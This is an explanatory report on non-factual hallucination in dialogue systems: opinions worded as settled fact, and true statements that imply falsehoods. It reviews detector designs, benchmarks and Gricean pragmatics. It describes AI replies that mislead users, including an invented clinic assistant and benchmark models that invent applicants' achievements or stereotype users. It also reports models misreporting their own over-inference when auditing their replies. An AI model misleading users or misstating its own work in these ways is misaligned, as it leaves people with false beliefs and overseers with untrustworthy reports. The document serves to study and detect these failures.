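# Non-factual hallucination in dialogue: opinion stated as fact, falsehood by implication, and how detectors handle them

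## Hallucination, dialogue and what a detector does

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by predicting likely next words. It can write fluent, confident sentences that the evidence available to it does not support. Researchers call such content hallucination when the model presents it as if it were supported. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) note in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* that the word originally meant something useful in computer vision, such as filling in plausible detail that a low-resolution image lacks.

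Most researchers use "hallucination" to mean a false statement of fact, such as a wrong date or an invented product detail, which *DialFork* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello et al., 2026) calls the dominant conception. But a conversational system can also mislead a user without stating a false fact, either by presenting a guess or an opinion as settled knowledge or by giving a true answer from which the user will conclude something false. Both cases fit poorly with the definitions researchers use, and therefore with hallucination detectors, the programs that apply those definitions automatically.

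### Against a source, against the world

Ji and colleagues give the standard definition of hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". This definition assumes a source, such as a document the model has to summarise. A hallucination is intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. In one of their examples, the source says the US approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary says 2021, which is intrinsic. In another, the source says trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun and the summary adds that China has begun them, which is extrinsic and might well be true.

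In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, some written by journalists and some by four systems of the time. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination. Most hallucinations were extrinsic, meaning they added information that wasn't in the article, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong.

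Researchers also commonly distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. An answer can have either one without the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a model is supposed to answer from that document and replies "Paris", its answer is factually correct but unfaithful to the source.

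Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two standards as formal tests. Let *a* be an answer, *c* any claim in it and *R* the reference against which someone checks it. Write $R \models c$ if *R* gives sufficient evidence for *c*, and $R \models \neg c$ if *R* contradicts it. The value 1 marks a hallucination:

$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R) = \mathbf{1}[\exists c \in a : R \not\models c]$$

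$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R) = \mathbf{1}[\exists c \in a : R \models \neg c \ \lor\ (\text{verifiable}(c) \land \neg\text{true}(c))]$$

The faithfulness test marks as a hallucination any claim that the reference doesn't support. The factuality test marks only a claim that contradicts the reference, or a specific factual claim (a date, a name, a number) that is untrue. If the reference answer to a quiz question is a novelist's name, and a model gives that name and adds the correct year of publication, only the faithfulness test marks a hallucination.

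A detector's instructions can affect how many answers it wrongly flags. Valjakka and colleagues collected human judgements of factual correctness for 900 answers, then asked several AI models to label the same answers. Of 300 answers written by a smaller model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 110 when its instructions described faithfulness and 20 when they described factual correctness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 27 and 17 respectively, so the size of the effect varies considerably between models.

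Bang and colleagues propose another definition, which reserves "hallucination" for conflict with the user's input or the model's training data and treats factuality as a separate problem. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, it is now wrong, but by their definition it has not hallucinated. They also exclude controversial statements that have some support in the training data. That would exempt many opinions, since almost any view has a defender somewhere on the web. The definition at the head of this section is stricter. Under its last clause, a reply goes beyond the evidence if it presents a view as settled when the evidence shows only that somebody holds it.

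### Two meanings of "non-factual hallucination"

In much of the literature, a non-factual hallucination is content that is both unsupported and false. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) labelled by hand 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items from 800 machine-written news summaries. Of these, 441 were true but unsupported by the source article, as when a summary expanded "Mr Juncker" into "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Another 421 were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm, and they called these non-factual. According to *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023), recent work on language models used "hallucination" only for non-factual or unverifiable content, which leaves no term for helpful additions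 that are true.

This sense is still used, though some cases fit it poorly. Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) apply it in *FFE-HALLU* to Persian idioms that a model has made up, but they grant that ordinary fact-checking cannot reliably expose them.

From here on the phrase has its other sense: a non-factual hallucination is one that is not an explicit false statement of checkable fact. The explicit kind, which most detectors target, is an asserted falsehood. An opinion stated as fact is a value judgement, contested view or guess that the model words as if it were settled; the "overclaim" category of Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, is a near relative. An implied falsehood is a false conclusion that a reasonable listener draws from a reply although no sentence in it states that conclusion. (Burdisso and colleagues describe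 yet another non-factual kind, procedural hallucination, in which an agent skips or repeats steps of a task while every sentence it produces is true. It is a fault in how the conversation runs, and a separate subject.)

An invented case contains both forms. A user asks an assistant whether Harbor Clinic is good for knee surgery. The assistant can consult the relevant records, and replies:

> "Harbor Clinic is on Mill Street. It is the leading clinic for knees. It had no deaths from knee surgery last year."

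The records confirm the address. They contain no ranking of clinics. They also show that Harbor did no knee operations last year.

The address is a plain fact. "It is the leading clinic for knees" is an opinion stated as fact, because nothing in the records ranks Harbor above other clinics and the sentence has no qualifier such as "I think" or "some patients say". The sentence about deaths is literally true, because no such operation took place. It is also the most dangerous, because a user who has just asked about knee surgery will take it to mean that Harbor operates on knees and does so safely. This is a falsehood conveyed by implicature, the inference a listener makes beyond the literal words by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative.

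Not everyone would call the sentence about deaths a hallucination. It scores 0 under both formal tests above, because the records support it and it is true. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, argues for a wider usage, in which any statement that leads the reader to a false belief counts, even if it is literally true. One of Reiter's examples is from an automatic basketball report: "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. The wider usage is harder to apply, because someone must judge what a reader would conclude, and readers differ. But it fits the purpose of the concept better. The user of the Harbor assistant wants to know where to have an operation, and the reply gives that user a false belief about this.

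### Why dialogue is harder than summarising

Every sentence of a summary should follow from the document, but dialogue has no such rule. Ji and colleagues describe the source in dialogue as the dialogue history, outside knowledge, or both. Unsupported content is also more acceptable in dialogue, because designers want a system to engage the user as well as stay faithful to the source.

People also say things that their source material does not support. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) examined human conversations in which one speaker had a snippet of reference text to draw on. Two linguists labelled 200 replies from one collection of these conversations, Wizard of Wikipedia, and found that 62% contained something the snippet did not support. They also classified what the speaker was doing in each reply, as disclosing an opinion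 or feeling, conveying objective information, advising, confirming, asking or acknowledging. Disclosure made up about half of the hallucinated material. Another class, "uncooperative", was for replies that the snippet fully supports but that may mislead. This comes close to implied falsehood, but the class also included incoherent replies, and most of the model-written replies in it were chunks of the snippet copied without regard to the conversation.

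Dziri and colleagues counted any opinion absent from the snippet as a hallucination. *TEA-Bench* (2026), a test of emotional-support assistants, instead uses a detector that checks factual and advisory content but ignores expressions of sympathy and generic coping suggestions. Neither rule distinguishes a harmless, openly personal preference from the same preference worded as a finding, which can do harm.

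Dialogue can contain many subjective claims. For *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) had annotators label 888 claims from four dialogue collections. The reference text supported 418 claims and gave no evidence either way for 213. Another 227 were out of scope, mainly because they were subjective, and 22 were admissions of not knowing. Only 8 contradicted the reference, even though the team had added dialogues in which it expected contradictions. The collections are older and the sample is modest, but subjective claims far outnumbered contradictions in it.

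Telling fact from opinion is hard. In *DialFact*, Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked annotators whether replies contained anything verifiable, and their agreement was only 0.49, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers attribute the disagreement to sentences like "Guns N' Roses was the greatest rock band of all time", which one person reads as a personal view and another as a claim that can be checked.

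A reply's meaning can also depend on earlier turns. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, one speaker mentions family in Ireland and the other replies, "I haven't been. Isn't it somewhere in north Pacific?" Only the earlier turn shows that the reply places Ireland in the wrong ocean. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) handles this with explicature, the full statement that results when context fills in a sentence's pronouns and gaps. A checker needs that step, but the step does not reveal an implied falsehood. Filling in the pronoun in the Harbor reply gives "Harbor Clinic had no deaths from knee surgery last year", which is still true.

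### Input, decision, output

A detector is any method that takes a reply, with or without evidence, and returns a label or score for hallucination. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, write it as a function *d*(*x*, *y*, *E*), where *x* is the input (in dialogue, the user's message and the turns before it), *y* is the reply and *E* is the evidence. The output may be a verdict on the whole reply or on each claim, or a marked stretch of text. If it is a score, someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. Some detectors split the reply into claims, some rate it whole, and some look for signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote it.

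Belikova and Rykov note that evidence may support a proposition, contradict it or leave it undetermined. A detector that works sentence by sentence should find the Harbor reply's address and its sentence about deaths supported, and its ranking undetermined. If the detector flags only contradictions, the whole reply passes. If it also flags everything undetermined, it catches "the leading clinic", along with every harmless remark the records don't cover. Neither setting flags the sentence about deaths, because the detector doesn't examine the false proposition that the sentence implies.

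Belikova and Rykov limit their survey to declarative content that can be true or false, which puts pure opinion at the edge of the field. However, one of the benchmarks they list, TofuEval, which concerns summaries of dialogue, has a label called "Stating Opinion as Fact".

### Misses and false alarms

A detector can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a hallucination that it passes. A false alarm is a sound reply that it flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector catches:

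$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

F1 combines them as their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either one is low.

Lewis and colleagues tested detectors on 250 dialogues in which a speaker contradicts an earlier turn and 250 without a contradiction. One detector was a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which they asked directly for a verdict. The others used their own system, VISTA, in which a language model (here GPT-5) splits each turn into claims and checks them one at a time. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

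| Detector | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correctly passed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, asked directly | 236 | 14 | 219 | 31 | 51.9% | 94.4% | 67.0% |
| VISTA with GPT-5, without the full dialogue | 38 | 212 | 17 | 233 | 69.1% | 15.2% | 24.9% |
| VISTA with GPT-5, with the full dialogue | 216 | 34 | 36 | 214 | 85.7% | 86.4% | 86.1% |

Llama-3.1-8B is right in 53% of cases and the version of VISTA without the full dialogue in 54%, but Llama flags nearly everything, while this version of VISTA passes nearly everything. Llama's F1 of 67.0% is barely above the 66.7% that a detector would score by flagging all 500 dialogues. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, one claim puts the assistant's brother outside town and another puts him in the city. Taken alone, the claims do not conflict, since there could be two brothers, and only the conversation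 makes clear that there is one. GPT-5 finds 216 contradictions with the full dialogue and 38 without it.

All these figures depend on how the test sentences were labelled. A detector that passes the sentence about deaths at Harbor Clinic counts as having missed a hallucination only if the sentence was labelled as one. If the labels follow either of Valjakka and colleagues' formal tests, the sentence is not a hallucination, and passing it counts as correct.

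## Opinion stated as established fact

Evidence bears on value judgements, contested views and guesses in different ways, so honest wording differs between them too.

### Taste, dispute and guesswork

*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) includes the example "Lionel Messi is the best soccer player in the world". This is a value judgement that match records cannot settle, because people disagree about how to weigh goals, trophies and style. The collapse of Bronze Age civilisations, an example from *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), did have real causes, but historians have not agreed on them. The same paper describes a hypothetical model that tells a user a package will arrive on Tuesday without access to any tracking data, though the courier may well know the answer.

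| | Worded as fact | Properly marked | Test of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste or value | Messi is the best soccer player in the world. | Many fans rate Messi the best player in the world. | Does it show who holds this view, or by what measure? |
| Contested question | Invasions by the Sea Peoples caused the Bronze Age collapse. | Historians disagree. Invasion by the Sea Peoples is one prominent explanation. | Do informed people who know this evidence still disagree? |
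| Guess | Your package arrives on Tuesday. | I can't see the tracking data, but packages often take three to five business days. | Would the evidence look any different if the guess were wrong? |

One sentence can fall into more than one row. "It is the leading clinic for knees" is a value judgement if "leading" means best, but a factual claim if it means busiest. The factual claim conflicts with the Harbor records, which list no knee operations at the clinic last year. The user can't tell from the reply which meaning applies.

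### The wording that does the work

A model often states an opinion as fact by leaving out the words that marked it as an opinion. For *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov et al., 2024), professional linguists checked 1,479 machine-written summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings. One of the paper's error types, "Stating Opinion as Fact", covers summary sentences that present someone's opinion in the source as fact. Its example is "Government intervention may be needed as airlines have forfeited the right to self-regulate." In the interview, the claim that airlines had forfeited this right was the opinion of one speaker, Trippler.

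The hedge in that sentence, "may", applies only to the government intervention. The opinion comes after "as", where English speakers put things they take for granted. A program that searched for hedging words would find "may" but would not detect that the opinion lacks the hedge it needs.

Superlatives such as "best" and "leading" imply that someone has made a comparison, and appeals to an unnamed consensus imply that many people have made it and agree. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model claiming that the construction of the Eiffel Tower is "widely recognized" as the event that started green architecture. No such consensus exists, but a reader cannot easily check the claim because it doesn't specify who holds this view.

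The choice of verb also affects how firmly a claim is stated. "The survey shows that patients are safer at Harbor" commits the speaker to the claim that patients are safer there, while "the survey suggests" does not. "Proves" and "confirms" are stronger still. Tang and colleagues have a separate error type for changes of tense or modality. In their example, a court ruling could let some students graduate, but the summary said that the judge had already allowed it.

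### Overclaiming in hallucination taxonomies

Huang and colleagues define an overclaim as a claim that lacks "universal validity due to subjective biases". They class it as fabrication, along with claims that nobody can verify. Mishra and colleagues have a similar type, "Subjective", for statements that concern real things but lack universal validity and often contain no facts. Their separate type "Unverifiable" covers factual claims that a web search neither supports nor refutes, such as the claim that Messi enjoys singing to his family. Their annotators marked the errors in three models' answers to 200 questions. Subjective statements made up 9.9% of the errors for ChatGPT, 8.6% for the smaller of two Llama 2 models and 5.8% for the larger.

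These definitions cover what a statement is about but not how the model words it. "I think Messi is the best player in the world" lacks universal validity just as much as the same sentence without "I think", so read literally, they also count an honestly marked opinion as a hallucination. The Eiffel Tower example fits poorly because whether people widely credit the tower with starting a movement is a factual question, and the answer is no. The *TofuEval* definition is better because it compares how the source presents a claim with how the reply presents it. But it needs a source that presents the claim as an opinion, and the Harbor records contain no opinion about the clinic.

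Other researchers have dropped or merged the category. *PFME* (2024) objects that the "Subjective", "Invented" and "Unverifiable" types of Mishra and colleagues lack standard criteria, and tries to redefine them. *FRED* (2025), which deals with financial text, makes the same complaint and merges all three into "Unverifiable". *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extends the taxonomy of Huang and colleagues to eleven types, none of which is overclaiming. It counts content that the input does not support as an error only if the task requires the model to keep strictly to the input.

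Belikova and Rykov also list the ANAH dataset, which has a "No Fact" label for sentences without checkable content. When Xu and colleagues tested a detector that uses this label, they had to convert it into a yes or no, and counted each "No Fact" as half a hallucination. The sentence about Messi is therefore an error for Mishra and colleagues, a candidate for "No Fact" in ANAH, and half a hallucination in the tests by Xu and colleagues if a detector gives it that label.

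### Opinions in the training data

Before the current generation of assistants, researchers trained dialogue models on conversations written for the purpose, and those conversations were full of opinions. In a 2022 audit, Dziri and colleagues found unsupported content in 62% of replies from Wizard of Wikipedia. They also examined 200 replies each from CMU-DoG, which is about films, and TopicalChat, which covers many subjects. Disclosure, the speech act of revealing one's opinions, feelings or experiences, accounted for 50.9% of the hallucinated content in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in TopicalChat.

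Dziri and colleagues then trained three models on each collection to see whether they would copy the habit or make it worse. GPT2 is a general language model. DoHA attends separately to the reference text and the conversation. CTRL is a version of GPT2 with control codes that steer it towards supported, less subjective replies. The table gives the percentage of replies with some hallucinated content.

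| Collection | People | GPT2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0 | 81.2 | 68.5 | 36.0 |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5 | 81.5 | 72.5 | 67.0 |
| TopicalChat | 63.9 | 79.0 | 78.0 | 65.2 |

Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models amplify hallucination, with the exception of CTRL on Wizard of Wikipedia. The evidence is strong for GPT2 and weaker for the others. Each figure is based on about 200 replies, so a gap of less than roughly nine points between a model and people could be chance. By that standard, DoHA did clearly worse than people only on TopicalChat, and CTRL did not do clearly worse on any dataset.

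GPT2 and DoHA mostly produced more disclosure. CTRL's training discouraged pronouns, which disclosure usually needs, and its hallucinations were mostly objective statements. On Wizard of Wikipedia, 42% of CTRL's replies were supported but uncooperative, compared with 8.5% of human replies.

The audit counts an opinion as a hallucination if it is absent from the snippet. A model trained on a sentence like "I love surfing" learns to claim the preference without having it, though the rule seems harsh on the people who wrote the conversations, since they were usually reporting real preferences. *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset built to remove this problem. Workers edited conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia, in which a "seeker" asks about a topic and a "wizard" answers from a snippet of text, so that the wizard would speak as a bot. In one conversation,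 the seeker asks whether the wizard surfs, and the original reply that it loves to surf is replaced with an explanation that it is a virtual bot and cannot, followed by a description of surfing from the snippet.

Their formal rule is strict. If $K_n$ is the set of facts available at turn *n* and $u_n$ is the reply, then

$$u_n \text{ is faithful} \iff \exists\, \Gamma_n \subseteq K_n,\ \Gamma_n \neq \varnothing,\ \text{such that } \Gamma_n \models u_n$$

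Here $\models$ means logical consequence, so the reply must be true if the facts in $\Gamma_n$ are true. An opinion that does not follow from the snippet breaks the rule, even if the wizard words it modestly. The rule applies only to the wizard, and the seeker may express any view. Workers edited 84.7% of the wizard's replies.

*FaithDial* does allow some opinion, though. In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful, and 36.2% of the faithful ones kept the conversation going with an opinion that the snippet supported. If the source includes critics' praise for a film, the wizard can pass that on, but it cannot add praise of its own.

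### Guesses about the user

Many current assistants keep a memory of the user and adapt their replies to it, which gives them many chances to guess. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) presents MirageBench, a benchmark that measures how far such replies go beyond what the user has revealed. It consists of 150 invented users, each with a profile of 15 attributes, such as occupation, diet and living situation. The model sees only three facts about each user, in the user's own words. One user is a software engineer in Seattle who went rock climbing last weekend and whose cat knocked over a cup of coffee.

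The model then performs six tasks for this user. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracts every claim about the user from the replies and sorts each into one of four classes: claims that restate the facts, extend them by one reasonable step, rest on a stereotype, or have no basis. The last two classes count as "over-inference". A person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing Claude's labels, and the two agreed on whether a claim was over-inference 95% of the time.

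Across 12 models and 143,616 claims, the over-inference rate ran from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, with a mean of 41.6%. It varied more between tasks than between models:

| Task | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
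| Plan a weekend in a new city | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

The table gives rates of unsupported claims, so it overstates how often the models passed off guesses as facts. The judge classified claims by whether they were supported and ignored hedging. One stereotyped claim that Sun and colleagues quote is that a software engineer's apartment "probably" has a modern design. The home and stress tasks also invited guesses by asking the model what it thinks, and every task included an instruction to be specific and personal.

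The letter of recommendation is a clearer case. An employer who reads that the applicant "demonstrated exceptional leadership" will take this as a report of something that happened, but three remarks about work, climbing and a cat are not evidence for it. The user did ask for a convincing letter, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the genre leads models to invent achievements.

The models did far better when Sun and colleagues asked them directly to list what they could infer from the three facts and explain why. The judge then found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. Models were less reliable when asked to audit replies they had already written. Qwen3-8B classed 13.0% of its own claims as over-inference, against the judge's 48.7%, while Kimi-K2.5 classed 58.2%, against the judge's 43.1%. A low self-reported rate may only mean that a model labels leniently. Across the 12 models,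 those that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it, but with so few models this could be chance.

A guess can also persist after the conversation ends. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues ran eight rounds of conversation for two of the invented users and had each model update a stored profile after every round. The average number of inferred attributes in GPT-5.5's profiles rose from 18.5 to 125. In GPT-5.4-nano's profiles, it rose only from 14.5 to 15, because the model replaced most of its entries each round.

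Two users are too few to establish typical numbers, and the instructions told models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, which encourages entries to accumulate. But Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model deleted an entry after a contradiction, though the instructions allowed it. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" for a user who later described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. Sun and colleagues recommend that memory systems tag each entry as stated by the user, inferred from evidence, or generated without evidence, so that the model can word later replies accordingly.

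### Three policies for a detector

The people who build a detector or label its test data must decide how to treat opinions. They can count every opinion as unsupported unless the source contains it, exempt opinions from checking, or judge whether the wording fits the evidence. Suppose the Harbor records did include one patient's review calling the clinic the leading one for knees. The three policies would then treat three possible replies as follows.

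| Reply | Unsupported unless in the source | Exempt | Wording must fit the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is the leading clinic for knees. | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| I like the sound of Harbor Clinic. | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| One patient's review calls it the leading clinic for knees. | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The strict policy is the easiest to apply consistently, because an annotator only has to check whether the source supports the reply and need not judge its tone. In the audit by Dziri and colleagues, linguists' agreement on Wizard of Wikipedia was 0.89 for whether the snippet supported a reply and 0.78 for the type of speech act. Non-experts' agreement was 0.75 and 0.61. The policy also suits an assistant that answers from records and has no experiences of its own to share. However, it flags a great deal of harmless conversation.

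The argument for exempting opinions is that a detector compares a reply with evidence, and no evidence can show that a matter of taste is wrong. A detector that marked such opinions as right or wrong would only reflect its builders' taste. Exempting opinions also prevents frequent alarms about pleasantries, which might lead users to ignore alarms. Xu and colleagues adopt a moderate version of the exemption, requiring support only in tasks that call for it. But a full exemption lets through "the leading clinic" and any other recommendation phrased as praise.

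Judging a sentence by its wording addresses the harm most directly. A user choosing a surgeon is misled by the impression that somebody has compared the clinics, and this policy flags the sentence for creating that impression. A system that follows it could also keep the opinion and say whose it is, whereas Mishra and colleagues would delete a subjective sentence to make a reply strictly factual. The policy is difficult to apply because an annotator has to judge how confident a sentence sounds as well as how strong the evidence is.

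The choice can affect many labels, since about a quarter of the dialogue claims that Lewis and colleagues sampled were out of scope, mostly because they were subjective.

### Norms of assertion, and where opinion begins

Philosophers of language have long held that speakers who assert something present themselves as in a position to know it. DeVilling applies this norm to language models without assuming that they have beliefs or intentions. Users treat a model's unhedged statement as a knowledge claim, so people can assess it as one. On this view, the confidence of a statement should match the evidence for it, which is the principle behind the third policy.

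DeVilling separates this from calibration, the statistical match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated. But if it words all 50 as "The answer is X", the user cannot see the 70% and will trust the 15 wrong answers as much as the others. DeVilling proposes a ratio to express the mismatch:

$$\Phi = \frac{E[\text{confidence}]}{E[\text{evidence support}]}$$

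DeVilling's ideal ratio divides the expected confidence of the wording, judged by its hedges and qualifiers, by the expected support from evidence. A value near 1 means the two match, a much higher value means overclaiming, and a much lower one means needless hedging. DeVilling grants that nobody yet has a good way to measure the denominator. A value of 1 also has no meaning until someone decides how many hedges correspond to how much evidence.

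The essay attributes overconfident wording to training that rewards answers people like, but it tests no models. The argument from norms does not depend on that explanation. It works well for guesses and contested questions, where evidence can be weaker or stronger. It applies less clearly to matters of taste. No amount of evidence would entitle anyone to assert flatly that Messi is the best player in the world, yet people often say such things, and listeners rarely take them for reports of fact.

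The main objection is that people disagree about where fact ends and opinion begins. *PFME* and *FRED* both raise this problem, and annotators disagreed over whether the claim that Guns N' Roses was "the greatest rock band of all time" could be checked. Mishra and colleagues report 75.1% agreement between annotators on whether a sentence contained an error, but only 60.3% on which type it was. If trained people cannot reliably say what an opinion is, a detector that exempts opinions will exempt different sentences depending on who labelled its data.

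The objection is most damaging to the exemption policy, which cannot work without a line between fact and opinion, while the strict policy hardly needs one. Judging by wording depends on that line less than it may seem, because an annotator can compare how sure the reply sounds with how sure the evidence allows anyone to be, without first classifying the sentence. Most readers should agree about a reply that says a package will arrive "on Tuesday" or states a cause of the Bronze Age collapse. They will still differ over bare superlatives, which some people hear as enthusiasm and others as a claim, so annotators have to judge those by the setting. Calling a group "the greatest rock band" in a chat about music is probably harmless, but calling a clinic "the leading clinic for knees" needs a source when the user is choosing where to have surgery.

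## Falsehood conveyed by implication

The Harbor records support "It had no deaths from knee surgery last year" as firmly as it is worded, but the statement leaves a user with the false belief that Harbor Clinic operates on knees. A reply can create such a belief through implicature, presupposition or a half-truth. The three overlap, but they work differently and need different corrections.

### Implicature

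*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) introduced the term "implicature" with a story about two people discussing a friend who now works in a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on. The other replies that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. The last remark states only that he has not been to prison, but the listener will wonder why anyone would mention it, and may conclude that he is the sort of person who would be tempted to steal.

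Grice explains such conclusions by treating conversation as a joint effort. Under the "cooperative principle", each speaker should contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Grice groups more specific rules, the maxims, into four categories and compares each category to helping someone with a practical task.

| Category | What a speaker should do | Practical parallel |
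|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more. | If I need four screws, hand me four, not two or six. |
| Quality | Don't say what you believe is false or lack adequate evidence for. | If my cake needs sugar, don't hand me salt. |
| Relation | Be relevant. | Don't hand me a good book while I'm mixing ingredients. |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly. | Show me what you are contributing, and don't dawdle. |

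An opinion stated as fact breaks the second rule under Quality, because the speaker lacks adequate evidence for it. The sentence about deaths keeps both Quality rules. It misleads because the user assumes that the reply also respects Quantity and Relation. Grice's general pattern of reasoning, applied to the user at Harbor, runs roughly as follows:

1. I asked whether Harbor is good for knee surgery, and the reply tells me that nobody died from knee surgery there last year.
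2. I have no reason to think that the assistant isn't cooperating.
3. If Harbor did no knee surgery, the number of deaths would be useless to me, and a cooperative speaker would have told me about the lack of surgery instead.
4. The assistant can expect me to work this out, and it has done nothing to stop me.
5. So the reply means that Harbor does knee surgery, and does it safely.

Every step is sensible, but the second is mistaken, so the conclusion is false. Grice lists several ways in which a speaker can fail to fulfil a maxim. A speaker can flout a maxim so openly that the listener looks for a hidden meaning, as with the remark about prison. A speaker can also opt out, for example by admitting they can't say more, or face a clash between giving enough information and having enough evidence. A speaker can also violate a maxim quietly, which may mislead the listener. The Harbor reply is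 a quiet violation because it leaves out the fact the user most needs without signalling the omission.

A speaker can cancel an implicature without self-contradiction, because it is not part of what the words mean. *Truthfully Misleading* (Reboul, 2021) gives the example "Peter has done some exercises, and even all of them." The word "some" suggests "not all", and the rest of the sentence cancels that suggestion. The implicature of the Harbor sentence can also be cancelled. "It had no deaths from knee surgery last year, but then it did no knee operations" is odd but consistent. Adding "but one knee patient died in surgery there last year" would contradict the sentence, because it states that there were no such deaths.

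Context can also cancel an implicature. In a regulator's table of surgical deaths at every clinic in the city, including dental clinics, a zero beside Harbor's name would not suggest that Harbor performs knee surgery. In a conversation with a patient, the assistant has to cancel the implicature explicitly, by stating the correction that the reply needs.

### How far the inference carries a listener

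*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) describes a family of models in which a listener looks for the most likely explanation of a speaker's choice of words. Many of these models use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of a hypothesis given new evidence. Here the hypothesis *K* is that Harbor does knee surgery, and the evidence *D* is that the speaker mentions that there were no deaths.

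Suppose the listener starts with a 0.5 chance that Harbor does knee surgery. Suppose also that a speaker would say "no deaths" with probability 0.3 if Harbor does knee surgery and 0.01 if it does not. These numbers are only illustrative. Then

$$P(K \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid K)\,P(K)}{P(D \mid K)\,P(K) + P(D \mid \neg K)\,P(\neg K)} = \frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 0.5} \approx 0.97$$

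The listener goes from even odds to near certainty that Harbor does knee surgery, although the sentence doesn't state it. The 0.3 need not be high, because a speaker could say many other useful things about a clinic that does the surgery. The shift depends on the ratio of 0.3 to 0.01, which means a speaker is thirty times more likely to make the remark about a clinic that does knee surgery than about one that doesn't.

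That ratio describes a cooperative person, and the assistant may not behave like one. It might behave like a simple program that prints "no deaths" whenever the deaths field in its database reads zero. If a clinic does no knee operations, the field always reads zero, so the program prints the sentence with probability 1. If nine in ten clinics that do operate on knees also had no deaths, a listener who knew all this and started at 0.5 would calculate 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5), or about 0.47, and would be slightly less confident than before that the clinic operates on knees.

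A language model learns from text whose writers mostly chose what was worth mentioning, so its remarks often carry the information that a person's would. But the user can't tell whether a remark reflects that kind of choice or the model has merely restated a field from a record.

The calculation is also hard to automate because it depends on what else the speaker might have said. Researchers commonly write out these alternatives by hand for each example, according to Tsvilodub and colleagues, who had language models propose them instead. The models did this well but were less reliable at judging the alternatives by theoretical or formal measures.

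### Presupposition

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. Reboul's example is a remark that John would make a good branch manager, "especially now that he has stopped drinking". This states that John does not drink now and takes for granted that he used to.

Linguists test for a presupposition by negating the sentence or turning it into a question. Take "Harbor's knee surgeon is available on Fridays." The negation is "Harbor's knee surgeon isn't available on Fridays", and the question is "Is Harbor's knee surgeon available on Fridays?" All three take for granted that Harbor has a knee surgeon. The information about Fridays does not survive in the same way, so it is what the sentence asserts. (The test has exceptions. A speaker can say "Harbor's knee surgeon isn't available on Fridays, because Harbor doesn't have one", which is why a presupposition only normally survives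 negation.)

A false presupposition is closer to an asserted falsehood than a false implicature is, because nobody can add "but Harbor has no knee surgeon" to the original sentence without contradiction. On the traditional view that Reboul describes, a false presupposition even leaves the main claim neither true nor false. It can still escape notice, because listeners check the main claim and accept the background without checking it. Reboul reports that in experiments by Mazzarella and colleagues (2018), people punished speakers less for implying false information than for asserting it, and trusted them more afterwards. They treated presupposed falsehoods much like asserted ones.

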